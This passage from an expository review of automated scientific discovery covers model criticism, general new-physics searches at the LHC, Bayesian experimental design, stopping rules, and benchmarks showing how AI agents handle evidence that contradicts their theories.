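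*The Hardness of Validating Observational Studies with Experimental Data* (2025) finds a similar imbalance in medicine and social science, where researchers may use a randomized experiment to check a larger observational study for bias. The experiment can reveal some biases, but unless researchers assume something about the form of the bias, no test can correctly confirm that it is within given limits more often than the test would do so by mistake. Every test also misses some biases, such as a large error that affects only a type of patient too rare to appear in the experiment.

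### Automated critics

In most of the examples so far, a person chose the statistic. *CriticAL* (Li, Vajipey and colleagues, 2024) gives this job to a language model. The model receives the program that defines the theory and a description of the data set, then writes short Python functions that each calculate one statistic that might reveal a flaw in the theory. Ordinary code, rather than the language model, then tests for these flaws by running the functions on the real and simulated data and calculating p-values.

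Trying many statistics raises the chance of a false alarm. With 24 independent statistics and a threshold of 5%, a correct model would fail at least one check about 71% of the time. CriticAL therefore uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of statistics, giving about 0.2% here. This controls false alarms, but a real discrepancy then has to be larger to be detected.

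In one experiment, Li and colleagues generated data in which the level of radon, a radioactive gas, depended on uranium in the soil and the floor where it was measured. They gave the critics a model that left out the floor and added two irrelevant variables with plausible names. CriticAL wrote twenty criticisms. Five passed the test, and four of those correctly identified the floor. A language model that simply looked at the data and predictions gave generic advice, which often led to revised models that included every available variable.

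Li and colleagues also tested CriticAL on deliberately flawed models, such as a bell curve for data with more extreme values. It detected more of the errors than checks on the mean and variance did at the same rate of false alarms, and that rate stayed close to the chosen threshold. For real data sets, a second language model used the criticisms to revise models written by people. The revised model predicted better by more than two standard errors in 82% of cases and worse by that much in 6%. These figures somewhat overstate the improvement because they count only the best of several revisions. A critic that read the model's program without using data also did fairly well. CriticAL beat it by more than two standard errors on 53% of the data sets and lost by that much on 29%, so some of the weaknesses must have been visible from the program alone.

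CriticAL's language model is not given the data or the predictions themselves. In one case it failed to detect that the model being tested predicted negative values for a quantity that cannot be negative, an error anyone could have noticed by looking at the numbers.

Auto-Psych, which shares two authors with CriticAL, puts this kind of critic inside a full research loop. *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop, which is much like AutoCog's. Auto-Psych's critic agent writes its own statistics to compare the best theory with the participants' answers.

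Auto-Psych studied why some sequences of coin flips look more random than others. After experiments with 359 people, it arrived at a theory in which each person has an ideal rate of switching between heads and tails and a personal dislike of long streaks. The theory predicted participants' answers much better than four theories from the literature. Auto-Psych also outperformed published theories in two other areas, using an existing data set for one of them.

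Prystawski and colleagues tested whether Auto-Psych could find a theory missing from its list. They removed one of the starting theories, used it to simulate participants' answers, and started Auto-Psych with the remaining theories. It reliably came close to the missing theory. That theory was probably in the language model's training data, so they also invented rules unlike anything in the literature, such as judging a sequence to be more random if it has more heads. Auto-Psych found these even more accurately. This is encouraging, though a rule about counting heads is simple to state in the system's programming language.

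*Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) describes a system that uses a failed check more directly. Its statistical software works with the current list of models and calls on a language model to suggest new ones only when the best model on the list predicts too badly. Murphy tested the system on chemical reactions, blood sugar and nerve cells.

### Searching for anything unexpected at the Large Hadron Collider

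Particle physicists have made the largest effort to test a theory without a specific rival. Their theory, the Standard Model, describes the known particles and every known force except gravity. Physicists know it is incomplete because it does not explain dark matter, the excess of matter over antimatter, or how neutrinos change from one type to another, and it conflicts with general relativity. Yet it has passed almost every test at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which smashes protons together.

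Most searches at the Large Hadron Collider look for one proposed particle at a time and can miss a particle that nobody has proposed. *MUSiC* (2020) describes a general search by CMS, one of the collider's large experiments. The software sorted collisions from 2016 into several hundred classes by the particles they produced, such as two electrons and a jet (a spray of particles). It compared each class with a detailed simulation of the Standard Model and looked for the range of energies with the largest discrepancy.

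So many comparisons will produce a large discrepancy somewhere by chance, which physicists call the look-elsewhere effect. To correct for this, the software simulated up to 10,000 data sets for each class and counted how often the Standard Model alone produced a discrepancy at least as large as the observed one anywhere in the distribution. The most extreme case had 6 collisions where the simulation predicted 0.84, and its p-value after this correction was 0.0038. But there were 498 classes of that kind, so about two should have p-values that low by chance. The search found no significant deviation. *A strategy for a general search for new phenomena* (2018) describes a general search by ATLAS, another of the collider's experiments.

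A search that finds no deviations is informative only if it could have detected one. To check this, the CMS physicists removed a known process, the production of a W boson together with a Z boson, from the simulation and compared the result with the real data. Several classes showed large deviations, mostly those with three electrons or muons, where the missing process should appear. Designers of automated research systems could run a similar test by removing a known mechanism from a theory and checking whether the system detects that the theory is incomplete.

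The search found simulated signals of a hypothetical heavy particle, the W′, with masses of 2, 3 and 4 TeV (a proton's mass is about 0.001 TeV), but missed one at 5 TeV. A search designed for the W′ used the same data to rule out masses up to 5.2 TeV. *MUSiC* left out some classes because the simulation was known to be unreliable there, so a deviation would have been a sign of a bad simulation instead of new physics.

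Combining all the comparisons into one overall test would make matters worse. Suppose 1,000 measurements each contribute the square of their deviation, in standard deviations, to a total. If the theory is right, the total will be about 1,000, give or take 45. A single deviation of five standard deviations, which would be very strong evidence on its own, adds only about 25. D'Agnolo and Wulzer proposed a neural network to find such deviations without anyone saying where to look. The network learns a function f, and the alternative to the Standard Model is

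rate of collisions of type x = Standard Model rate × e^f(x).

Where f is zero the two agree, and where it is positive there are more collisions than the Standard Model predicts. Training makes this alternative fit the data as well as possible, and the test statistic is

t = 2 × ln(likelihood under the trained alternative / likelihood under the Standard Model).

A flexible network can always find some pattern in noise, so t has to exceed what the same procedure gives on data simulated from the Standard Model. The function f also shows which collisions are responsible for a large t. *Learning new physics efficiently with nonparametric methods* (2022) replaces the neural network with other flexible functions. *Learning New Physics from an Imperfect Machine* (2021) deals with errors in the simulation. A slightly wrong detector setting can produce a large deviation, so the method estimates how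 much of the deviation such settings could explain and subtracts it.

More recently, CMS used five machine-learning methods to look for unusual pairs of jets. Vami (2026), in *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment*, reports that none found a deviation above three standard deviations, and the largest was 2.9. All five were more sensitive than a search that did not use the jets' internal structure, but less sensitive than a search designed for the specific signal. In a separate trial, the physicists tested one kind of method on the top quark without labeling which collisions contained one, and it found a clear signal. By examining which features had mattered, they could tell that the unknown particle had a mass of about 173 GeV (0.173 TeV), broke up into three parts, and produced a bottom quark, all of which match the top quark.

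All of these searches depend on which collisions the experiment keeps. The LHC produces about 40 million collisions a second, and in 2016 CMS stored only about 1,000 a second. The electronics that select them are called the trigger. If the trigger keeps only what physicists already expect to be interesting, evidence of anything else is lost. To reduce this risk, CMS has added two networks to its trigger, AXOL1TL and CICADA, which learn what ordinary collisions look like and keep the unusual ones. According to Vami, they selected more than four billion collisions in 2024. ATLAS has its own version, GELATO. Giacalone (2026) reports in *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation* that GELATO's final stage was accepting only one collision every ten seconds, against a target of ten per second.

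The Standard Model predicts many rare collisions, so an unusual one is not necessarily evidence against it. The networks preserve data for later tests, but they detect some kinds of collisions better than others. *Machine Learning on Heterogeneous, Edge, and Quantum Hardware for Particle Physics (ML-HEQUPP)* (2026) describes AXOL1TL as most sensitive to particles that arrive in tight groups, and CICADA as good at detecting large numbers of low-energy particles.

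An automated research system that had only the LHC's data and the Standard Model would have little reason to think anything was missing. Physicists know the model is incomplete because astronomers observed the effects of dark matter and other experiments detected neutrinos changing type. No statistic computed from the proton collisions recorded so far could have provided that information.

### Good predictions from the wrong law

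A theory can also pass a test on new data while being wrong about the mechanism. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (Chauhan, 2026) tests this with a benchmark called Synthetic Universes. An AI agent receives measurements from a simulated world and has to report the law behind them. In some worlds the law is familiar, and in others Chauhan has altered it. For example, air resistance might grow with speed to the power 1.6 instead of in proportion to speed. Chauhan scores each reported law separately on whether it has the right form and on how well it predicts, both as the observed motion continues and from a new starting point.

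| Altered law | Familiar exponent | True exponent | Predicted well | Recovered the exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drag | 1 | 1.6 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Gravity | 2 | 2.3 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Spring | 1 | 1.3 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

All five drag laws predicted well, but only one had the right exponent. In one of the other four cases, the agent estimated an exponent of about 1.54 but still reported linear drag because it was simpler. For gravity, most of the agents found the right exponent but predicted poorly, possibly because small errors build up over several orbits.

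The study was unfinished. Chauhan had attempted only 23 of the 60 planned trials, all with one type of agent, and only two of the completed trials used a familiar law. The results therefore cannot show whether the agents preferred linear drag because they knew it from training. Chauhan also hadn't finished checking whether the data were good enough to identify the altered laws. But the drag result doesn't depend on a large sample, since one wrong law that passes is enough to show that passing doesn't guarantee the mechanism is right.

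Murphy describes a simulated chemical reaction for which the Model Discovery Agent returned the true law multiplied by three spurious factors. The result still met the benchmark's standard for accuracy. Murphy deliberately scores the system on its predictions, because different hidden mechanisms can lead to nearly the same predictions. This is sensible for someone who needs predictions, but a high score doesn't establish which mechanism is correct.

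In the drag example, a test at a much higher speed would have been more revealing. Suppose a linear law gives the correct drag at an object's typical speed. Within 20% of that speed, the law is off by at most about 14%. At ten times that speed, the true drag is about 40 times as large, but the law predicts only a tenfold increase.

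## Choosing experiments and deciding when to stop

A test at ten times the usual speed would have exposed the wrong drag law, but an agent needs a reason to run it. Most automated research systems choose experiments based on the theories they already have, and they often use the same theories to judge whether more experiments are worthwhile.

### Measuring where the theories disagree

AutoCog designs each experiment so that its two current theories predict different choices. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, review the general version of this rule, which scores each possible experiment e by its expected information gain:

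gain(e) = average of ln[P(result | theory, e) / P(result | e)].

The average runs over the theories, weighted by their current probabilities, and over the results each one predicts. P(result | e) is the combined prediction of the whole list. If two equally probable theories make the same prediction, the ratio is always 1 and the gain is 0. If one predicts with certainty that a lamp will light and the other that it won't, the ratio is 2 and the gain is ln 2, or about 0.69, which is the maximum for two theories.

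The rule works well when the true structure is among the candidates. In *Adversarial Causal Intervention Falsification*, Eslami (2026) considers four variables in a chain, where each neighboring pair has a causal link of unknown direction. The three links allow eight possible structures. The first experiment forces a change in one of the middle variables and records which others respond. This identifies four of the structures and narrows the rest to pairs, which a second experiment separates. The rule needs 1.5 experiments on average, compared with 2.24 when experiments are chosen at random.

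AI agents hardly follow the rule even in cases like this. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models simulated organisms with 20 genes and one hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity. Of the agents' 6,596 experiments on the relevant organisms, 24.1% could separate the true fault from another that explained the same symptoms, compared with 19.2% expected from random choice. Running more experiments didn't help. Models found the fault 26% of the time when they ran more experiments than their own median, and 29% of the time when they ran fewer.

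### When every theory leaves out the same thing

The gain formula counts only disagreement among the listed theories. If they all share an omission, they may all make the same wrong predictions. *Learning to Outgrow a Theory* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves with a very small example that a system following the rule can then never discover the omission.

The system can run two experiments. According to its theories, experiment 1 gives results around an unknown average θ, and experiment 2 gives results around 0. Both have noise with standard deviation σ. In reality experiment 1 behaves as the theories say, but the results of experiment 2 center on some other number, Δ. If vₙ is the remaining variance of θ after n measurements, then

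gain(experiment 1) = ½ ln(1 + vₙ/σ²)

gain(experiment 2) = 0.

The first gain is always above zero, because no finite number of measurements determines θ exactly. The second gain is zero, because every theory on the list makes the same prediction. A system that always picks the experiment with the larger gain will therefore repeat experiment 1 indefinitely, however large Δ is.

Suppose the noise and the initial uncertainty about θ both have a standard deviation of 1. The gain from experiment 1 is then 0.35 at first, 0.04 after 10 measurements and 0.005 after 100. A system instructed to stop when the best available gain falls below 0.01 would stop after 49 measurements. By then it would know θ to within about 0.14, and no remaining experiment would seem worth running. A posterior predictive check would find nothing wrong, because the theories are right about experiment 1. But if Δ is 10, a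 single measurement in experiment 2 would have shown that every theory on the list was wrong, so the system would have stopped too early even though its calculations were correct.

Real cases are rarely this extreme, but Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, explain why the problem is general. A system that chooses its own data uses its model both to select experiments and to interpret them. The paper divides the system's prediction error into three parts. The first is the distance between the truth and the best model in the class, and the second is the distance between that best model and the one the system fitted. The third depends on whether those two errors add up or partly cancel. The usual gain formula ignores this third part, and it also ignores whether the experiments resemble the conditions in which someone will use the model. Adding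 terms for both improved predictions in the paper's tests.

Other papers change the goal of choosing an experiment. *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification* (2023) proposes separate scores for how efficiently an experiment uses data, how robust its results are to model error, and how well it would detect a failure of the model. Experiment 1 above uses data very efficiently but is useless for detecting such a failure. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) instead proposes choosing the experiment that does best under the least favorable conditions.

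The usual rule can also lead a system to a gap by luck. Straight lines with slightly different slopes disagree most at the largest permitted x, so a system fitting y = slope × x would measure at x = 100. The leveling-off curve also departs furthest from the line there. The rule fails when the theories' disagreements and their shared error occur at different values of x.

### A hidden peak

Cang (2026), in *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery*, built a task in which they do lie in different places. Two AI agents, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, had to find an equation linking a quantity y to three variables. As the first variable increases, y rises and levels off. As the second increases, y declines smoothly, except for a narrow peak that covers 7% of that variable's range. The third variable has no effect. The top of the peak is 31 standard deviations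 of noise above the smooth curve, so a well-placed measurement would almost certainly detect it.

Cang ran 32 paired trials, each with the peak in a different place. Both agents started with the same four data points, all outside the peak. In each of 12 rounds, they could propose up to three equations and choose two new conditions to measure. The software measured each condition twice. A trial counted as solved if the top-ranked equation predicted new points to within about the measurement noise, which was impossible unless the equation included the peak.

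For comparison, Cang calculated how often two methods that fit no equations would measure inside the peak. With random choice, each of the 24 measurements has a 7% chance of falling inside the peak, so at least one does in 1 − 0.93²⁴ = 82% of trials. Bisection always measures the middle of the widest gap in the second variable.

| Method | Measured inside the peak | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 19 of 32 trials (59%) | 7 |
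| GPT-6.1-Sol | 1 of 32 (3%) | 0 |
| Random choice | 82% expected | fits no equations |
| Bisection | 32 of 32 (100%) | fits no equations |

Bisection had an unfair advantage because it used the knowledge that the peak was in the second variable. Random choice reached the peak more often than either agent without using that knowledge.

Two sensible rules combined to produce this result. The software ranked equations by the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, where lower is better:

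BIC = misfit + k × ln N.

The misfit is the sum of squared errors in units of the noise, k is the number of adjustable parameters, and N is the number of measurements. A peak needs three extra parameters, for its height, center and width. If no measurement lies inside the peak, these parameters raise the penalty without reducing the misfit, so equations with a peak rank below smooth ones. In the rounds before a measurement landed in the peak, the top-ranked equation predicted a peak at least 2 standard deviations high less than 1% of the time.

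The remaining smooth curves were steep near zero on the second variable and nearly flat further along, so small differences in their parameters made them disagree most near zero. They agreed across the unmeasured gap. The three leading equations disagreed most inside the peak region in only 0.8% of Sonnet's rounds and 2.0% of GPT-6.1-Sol's. GPT-6.1-Sol typically measured at points with 92% of the maximum disagreement, compared with 48% for Sonnet. It took 70% of its measurements at two values, 0 and 2. In its typical round, the largest disagreement was only 0.68 standard deviations of noise, so it was using its budget to separate almost identical curves.

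In one of its trials, Sonnet escaped only after measuring well inside the peak. In round 5 it measured near the peak's edge, where the peak raised the reading by 1.6 standard deviations. With 28 measurements by then, three more parameters carried a penalty of 3 × ln 28, or about 10 points, while explaining two readings that far off would improve the score by only about 2 × 1.6² = 5 points, so the smooth curve still scored better. In round 9 a measurement well inside the peak was 15.7 standard deviations above the curve, which raised the possible improvement to nearly 500 points. Sonnet added a peak in the next round and later recovered the equation.

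Cang ran 32 more trials with Sonnet, for a total of 64, to study what happened after it reached the peak. Sonnet reached the peak in 32 of the 64 trials and recovered the law in 11 of those. It succeeded in all 10 trials in which it measured at three or more positions across the peak, in one of the 5 with two positions, and in none of the 17 with one. This is expected for a shape with three unknowns, though the causation probably runs both ways, because an agent that already suspects a peak will measure around it. Timing also mattered. Sonnet recovered the law in 9 of the 11 trials in which it got a reading at least 10 standard deviations high by round 9, and in none of the 8 in which it first got one later. In those 8 trials, the fixed limit of 12 rounds left at most two more rounds after that reading.

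The study does not establish that following disagreement caused GPT-6.1-Sol to do worse than Sonnet, since Cang did not tell either agent how to choose and the two models differ in many ways. Some of Sonnet's success also came from its habit of measuring at whole numbers. Both agents chose whole numbers for about four-fifths of their measurements, and Sonnet worked through most of those from 0 to 10. It reached 19 of the 23 peaks that contained a whole number and none of the 9 that fell between whole numbers. But the study does show that capable agents can miss a very large effect because their theories give them no reason to look for it.

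### Would random experiments be better?

In *Against theory-motivated experimentation in science*, Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman compared strategies for choosing experiments in 9,060 simulations of scientific communities. Their simulated scientists were small neural networks that tried to summarize an unknown world with a limited number of features. Some chose experiments to confirm their theories, some to falsify them, and some to resolve disagreements with colleagues. All three groups gathered narrower data than scientists who experimented at random. Those data were easier to explain, so the groups explained their own data better, but they explained the world worse. In the Santa Fe Institute's *Reassessing the scientific method* (2026), which reports the published version, Dubova calls this an "illusion of progress" but adds that it is too early for scientists to give up designed experiments.

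That caution is right because, in the simulations, a scientist who wanted to resolve a disagreement could only choose a new experiment close to an old one, a severe handicap that real laboratories don't share. Musslick, Hewson and colleagues (2023) removed this restriction in *An Evaluation of Experimental Sampling Strategies for Autonomous Empirical Research*. Their system could choose any permitted condition while fitting a simple regression to data from four simulated psychology tasks. Random choice still did better in most comparisons, again because the theory-driven strategies covered too little of the range of conditions. But in a task about choosing between gambles, the best strategy was to measure where a neural network predicted the regression's largest errors.

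Ma and colleagues found the opposite ranking in simulated physical systems. With up to 32 experiments, measuring where the candidates disagreed recovered the missing mechanism in 58% of cases, compared with 47% for spreading the experiments evenly. This is probably because many of their missing mechanisms, such as saturation, affect a large part of the range, whereas Cang's peak affected 7% of it. Neither strategy is best everywhere, and a system that doesn't know what its theory lacks can't know which strategy to use.

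### Testing a change together with an experiment

Ma and colleagues propose a third strategy, in which the system suggests changes to its theory before the data require them. It pairs each structural change with an experiment that would show whether the change is necessary. A system working with the straight line might pair "add leveling off" with "measure at x = 100". The changes come from a fixed vocabulary that includes saturation, interactions between variables, outside forces, delays, hidden variables and altered measurements.

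To rank the pairs, the system calculates how far the changed theory's predictions would be from those of the current one:

score = minimum over θ of the average over experiments of D(changed theory, current theory with parameters θ),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The same parameters θ have to serve for every experiment. A reading of 9.1 at x = 10 fits a line with a slope of 0.91, and a reading of 50 at x = 100 fits a slope of 0.5, so a system that measured at only one of these points would never find anything wrong with straight lines. No single slope fits both. With equal numbers of readings at each point, the best compromise misses the value at x = 10 by about 4 units. When Ma and colleagues let the current theory use new parameters for each experiment, their method's success rate fell from 89.5% to 70.5%.

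A high score decides only which experiment to run. To reject the current class of theories, the system needs actual results Y₁, Y₂, ..., Yₙ, from which it calculates an evidence ratio:

Eₙ = [q₁(Y₁) × q₂(Y₂) × ... × qₙ(Yₙ)] / [maximum over θ of p_θ(Y₁) × p_θ(Y₂) × ... × p_θ(Yₙ)].

Here qₛ(Yₛ) is the probability that the changed theory gave to result s before the system saw it, and p_θ is the probability under the current class with parameters θ. The comparison favors the current class, which can choose its best parameters after all the results are in. The system rejects the class when the ratio reaches 1/α. If the class does contain the truth, then

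P(Eₙ ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α,

no matter how often the system checks or how it uses earlier results to choose the next experiment.

*Universal Inference* (Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan, 2019) uses the idea behind this guarantee to build tests for models that standard methods can't handle. The system is like a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets against the current theory at odds that would be fair if the theory were right. If the theory is right, the gambler's expected wealth never exceeds one dollar, so the chance of ever reaching 40 dollars is at most 1 in 40. The gambler has to place each bet before seeing the result, so the system must fix each qₛ in advance. Otherwise it could choose qₛ to match a result it had already seen.

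In the two-experiment example, suppose the noise is 1 and the changed theory predicts an average of 2 for experiment 2 instead of 0. A reading Y then multiplies the ratio by e^(2Y − 2). If the changed theory is right, a typical reading of 2 multiplies it by 7.4, and two such readings bring it to 55. If the current theory is right, a typical reading of 0 divides it by 7.4.

A system that revises its theory several times has several chances to reject a correct one. Ma and colleagues therefore raise the threshold for rejection at each stage, from 40 to 120 to 240 and so on, which keeps the total chance of a false rejection below 5%. In their tests, the false rejection rate at the first stage was 2.1%, below the permitted 2.5%.

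The choice of experiment determines how quickly evidence builds up. Reaching a ratio of 40 takes about ln 40 = 3.7 units of evidence on the logarithmic scale. Measurements spread evenly from x = 1 to x = 10 provide at best about 0.006 units each against the straight line, so the system would need more than 600 of them. Measurements split between x = 10 and x = 100 provide about 4 units each on average, so a few would be enough.

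Ma and colleagues trained the method on 2,000 simulated systems and tested it on 400 others, with a limit of 32 experiments per system.

| Method | Recovered the exact mechanism | Experiments used |
|---|---|---|
| Spread experiments evenly | 47.0% | 30.9 |
| Measure where candidates disagree | 57.8% | 28.7 |
| Revise when residuals are large | 62.0% | 25.1 |
| Start with a much larger list of theories | 77.0% | 26.8 |
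| Use the evidence ratio, but choose changes and experiments separately | 79.5% | 21.6 |
| Choose changes and experiments together | 89.5% | 18.7 |

Searching the larger list required fitting 422 candidate models per system, compared with 46 for the new method, and still recovered fewer mechanisms. Having the right theory on the list is not enough if the experiments can't distinguish it from the others. The new method depends on what it learned in training about where omissions tend to show up. When Ma and colleagues left one type of mechanism out of training but kept it in the vocabulary, recovery fell to 79.2%.

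### What "none of my theories is adequate" depends on

Ma and colleagues also tested 200 systems whose true mechanism was outside the vocabulary, such as hysteresis, in which the response depends on whether a variable is rising or falling. The correct answer for these systems was that the vocabulary was insufficient. The method gave this answer in 88% of cases and accepted a false model in 5.5%. The corresponding rates were 70% and 14% for the version that chose changes and experiments separately, and 42% and 31% for spreading experiments evenly. An automated research system can therefore often recognize that it lacks the right theory even when it cannot state that theory.

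The guarantee limits how often the system will reject a class that contains the truth, but not how often a wrong class will survive. When the missing mechanism had only a weak effect on the available experiments, the method rejected the class 80.5% of the time, compared with 93.9% for mechanisms that were easier to detect, and typically needed twice as many experiments. If none of the permitted experiments can reveal a mechanism, the class will survive however long the system runs.

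The class also includes assumptions about noise. Suppose experiment 2 centers on 0, as the current theory says, but the noise is twice as large as the theory assumes. A single reading then has about an 8% chance of pushing the ratio past 40, although the permitted rate over the whole stage is 2.5%. The verdict would be correct in that the class as stated is wrong, but the law could stay and only the error estimate would need to change. Scientists have underestimated their errors often enough that an automated system should check for this before it looks for new physics.

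Simpler methods depend on a threshold that somebody has to choose. Shah and Kartik (2026), in *When Should an AI Scientist Stop?*, describe CARTOGRAPH, a system that can either settle on a model or reject all of them. It declares a question "resolved" when its experiments have settled every disagreement among the models in its library. Shah and Kartik stress that the best model may still be wrong, so CARTOGRAPH separately measures how badly that model fits and rejects the whole library if the misfit exceeds 0.25.

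CARTOGRAPH was tested on three ways in which the body can process a drug, none of which the three models in its library could represent. In each case it tentatively identified one of its models in the first two rounds and withdrew the claim later, as the misfit grew. A system that stopped at its first identification would have been wrong all three times. The final misfits were 0.34, 0.33 and 0.26, compared with 0.13 for a control case that the library could represent. With a threshold of 0.30, CARTOGRAPH would have accepted a wrong model in one case, and with 0.35 in all three. The case it came closest to missing was saturable elimination, in which the body's capacity to remove the drug levels off, much like the curve in the earlier example. The models' uncertainty about their predictions gave no warning in any of the cases, because it was low for each model even when the whole library was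 wrong.

Shah and Kartik also applied the misfit test to 40 claims by A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that makes inorganic materials. It flagged all four claims that experts later judged inconclusive and 4 of the 36 they confirmed. A standard measure of fit on its own flagged none of the four. This is encouraging, but there were only four inconclusive claims, and Shah and Kartik had set the threshold using the confirmed ones.

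### The cost of exploring where no theory points

Cang recommends spreading early experiments across the wide unmeasured gaps and then concentrating on anything unexpected. With one variable, covering the gaps takes few experiments. A grid of 14 evenly spaced points is certain to hit any peak that covers 7% of the range, while random choice needs 42 points for a 95% chance. The number of points needed rises steeply if the peak is narrow in several variables at once.

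| Variables in which the feature covers only 7% of the range | Evenly spaced grid, certain to hit | Random choice, 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 42 |
| 2 | 196 | 610 |
| 3 | 2,744 | 8,733 |

A laboratory that grows cells or treats patients can't run thousands of experiments overnight, as a simulation can. The table also shows only whether a measurement landed in the feature, not whether the system recognized it. In Cang's trials, Sonnet often measured the peak near its edge, or where the first variable made it small, and usually mistook the reading for noise.

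A common compromise is to reserve part of the budget for exploration. Ma and colleagues' method gives exploration a weight of 10%. In Cang's task, 10% would be two or three of the 24 conditions, with about a one in six chance of hitting the peak. Exploring with half the budget would raise that chance to 58% and leave six rounds for follow-up. Dubova and colleagues' theory-driven scientists also chose 10% of their experiments at random, and they still did worse than scientists who chose every experiment at random. But if there is no hidden feature, each exploratory measurement takes the place of one that could have made the current theory more precise. The right share depends on how likely a hidden feature is and how much it would matter, and the current theories contain no information about either.

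The usual stopping rules don't take this into account. A fixed number of rounds, a posterior above 0.8 and a small expected gain can each end an inquiry while most of the range is unmeasured. A better rule would also require the system to calculate what it could have missed. For instance, after 24 random measurements in Cang's task with no sign of a peak, it could report an 18% chance that it had never measured inside a peak of that width, and then decide whether 18 more measurements were worth making to get this chance below 5%. GPT-6.1-Sol could not have calculated even that chance, because it had hardly measured anywhere except at 0 and 2.

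## What AI agents do when the evidence contradicts their model

An experiment that exposes a gap in an agent's model is useful only if the agent acts on the result. In Cang's hidden-peak trials, Sonnet often took a reading inside the peak and treated it as noise.

When evidence contradicts its model, an agent has to notice that the result doesn't fit. It then has to blame the theory rather than noise, a faulty instrument or its own code. It has to change its conclusion, and the range or probability it reports has to reflect what it still doesn't know. Suppose a fitted straight line predicts 93 at x = 100 and the reading is 50. An agent might never compare the two numbers, or it might compare them and decide that the sensor is broken. It might write in its notes that the line looks wrong but submit it anyway. Or it might switch to a curve and report the curve's parameters to three decimal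 places, without allowing for other curves that might fit.

### The picture from older models

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times on eight kinds of task, from running molecular simulations to identifying the ions in a solution. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, which date from 2024 and 2025. For a sample of the runs, a language model labeled each step in the agent's written record, or trace, as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence and so on, and linked the steps that depended on one another. Evidence that the agent ignored therefore has no link to any later step.

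Agents ignored evidence in 68% of the traces and stated a hypothesis they never tested in 53%. In 26%, they revised a hypothesis because of evidence against it. In one trace, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trying to identify an unknown compound. It looked up 20 candidate structures with the right chemical formula, including the correct one, then kept guessing without consulting the list.

Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* points out that the 68% is the share of tasks in which an agent ignored evidence at least once. An agent that gathers more results has more chances to ignore one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest rate of ignored evidence, 81%, but it also revised its hypotheses most often, in 41% of traces, compared with 21% for GPT-4o and 13% for GPT-OSS-120B. An agent whose first hypothesis is right has nothing to revise, so the 26% does not measure how often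 agents gave up refuted hypotheses. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models tested, also labeled the traces, though experts who reviewed 25 of them agreed with 95.7% of the labels.

Ríos-García and colleagues also compared the effect of the model with that of the scaffold, the software that formats its prompts and runs its tools. The model's reasoning ability, which they measured with separate questions, accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the scaffold for 1.5%. But they tried only two general-purpose scaffolds, which differed mainly in how the agent writes its tool calls.

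Extra context did little to correct a bad line of reasoning. When agents had to identify ions or compounds, steps from an earlier successful run helped only if they formed a nearly complete solution. Seeing the late steps of a failed run cut the agents' success rate to 12% or less, because the agents tended to continue from the mistake.

### Software that keeps track of conflicts

A scaffold designed to make an agent update its beliefs can help somewhat. When Takahara and Mizoguchi let an agent plan its own work, it formed and tested hypotheses but never stated a belief and updated it. Their hypothesis register made it do both, because the agent had to link each change in probability to a specific piece of evidence.

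*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* classifies the failures of a small model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, on two benchmarks, one about altered physical laws and the other about the speeds of chemical reactions. In roughly a quarter of the failures, the agent recognized that the evidence conflicted with its hypothesis but kept the hypothesis. The researchers then added their scaffold, EPICOMPASS, which rechecks every hypothesis against all the evidence after each experiment, and measured its effect on errors. The table gives the share of 243 runs on the physical laws benchmark that contained each error.

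| Error | Standard scaffold | EPICOMPASS |
|---|---|---|
| Making claims that the agent's own data do not support | 25.1% | 19.8% |
| Searching too narrow a range of hypotheses | 16.9% | 14.8% |
| Keeping a hypothesis despite a recognized conflict | 15.7% | 9.5% |

The share of laws that the agent recovered rose from 46.6% to 60.9%. Failures to revise fell most and narrow searching fell least, probably because software can keep showing an agent conflicting evidence, but the agent still has to think of another hypothesis.

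### A heated plate and an incomplete simulator

An agent's notes don't show whether its final numbers can be trusted. *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) tests this with a standard laboratory problem. The agent receives a plate of unknown material. A heater warms the front, the back loses heat to the air, and thermometers record the temperature. The agent must report how easily heat flows through the material (its conductivity, k), how much heat the material stores, and how fast the back loses heat. For each property, it also gives a range it is 95% sure contains the true value. It starts with data from one experiment, can design four more, and has a simulator it can fit to the data.

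The simulator describes a plain, one-piece plate. In 38 of the 93 tasks, the sample has a feature the simulator lacks: a glued joint, a front that radiates heat, a conductivity that changes with temperature, or heat loss through the sides. The sample is a more detailed simulation, so Weston and colleagues know the true values exactly. In other tasks the physics is right, but the simulator uses steps that are too coarse or the data can't determine the values. About 30% of all the tasks are controls with nothing wrong, which penalize an agent that distrusts every simulator.

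In one practice task with a glued joint, the simulator's best fit looks nearly perfect on a graph, but the conductivity it gives is 12% too low. The residuals reveal the problem because they follow a pattern and reach about 25 times the noise. The misfit should be fairly easy to notice in this test, since the fitting tool reports its size after each fit.

Weston and colleagues grade each range with the interval score, which works on a logarithmic scale (base 10):

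score = width of the range + 40 × distance by which the range misses the truth.

Lower is better. Suppose the true conductivity is 0.70.

| Reported range | Contains 0.70? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.68 to 0.72 | Yes | 0.025 |
| 0.35 to 1.40 | Yes | 0.60 |
| 0.80 to 1.75 | No | 2.66 |
| 1.15 to 1.25 | No | 8.66 |

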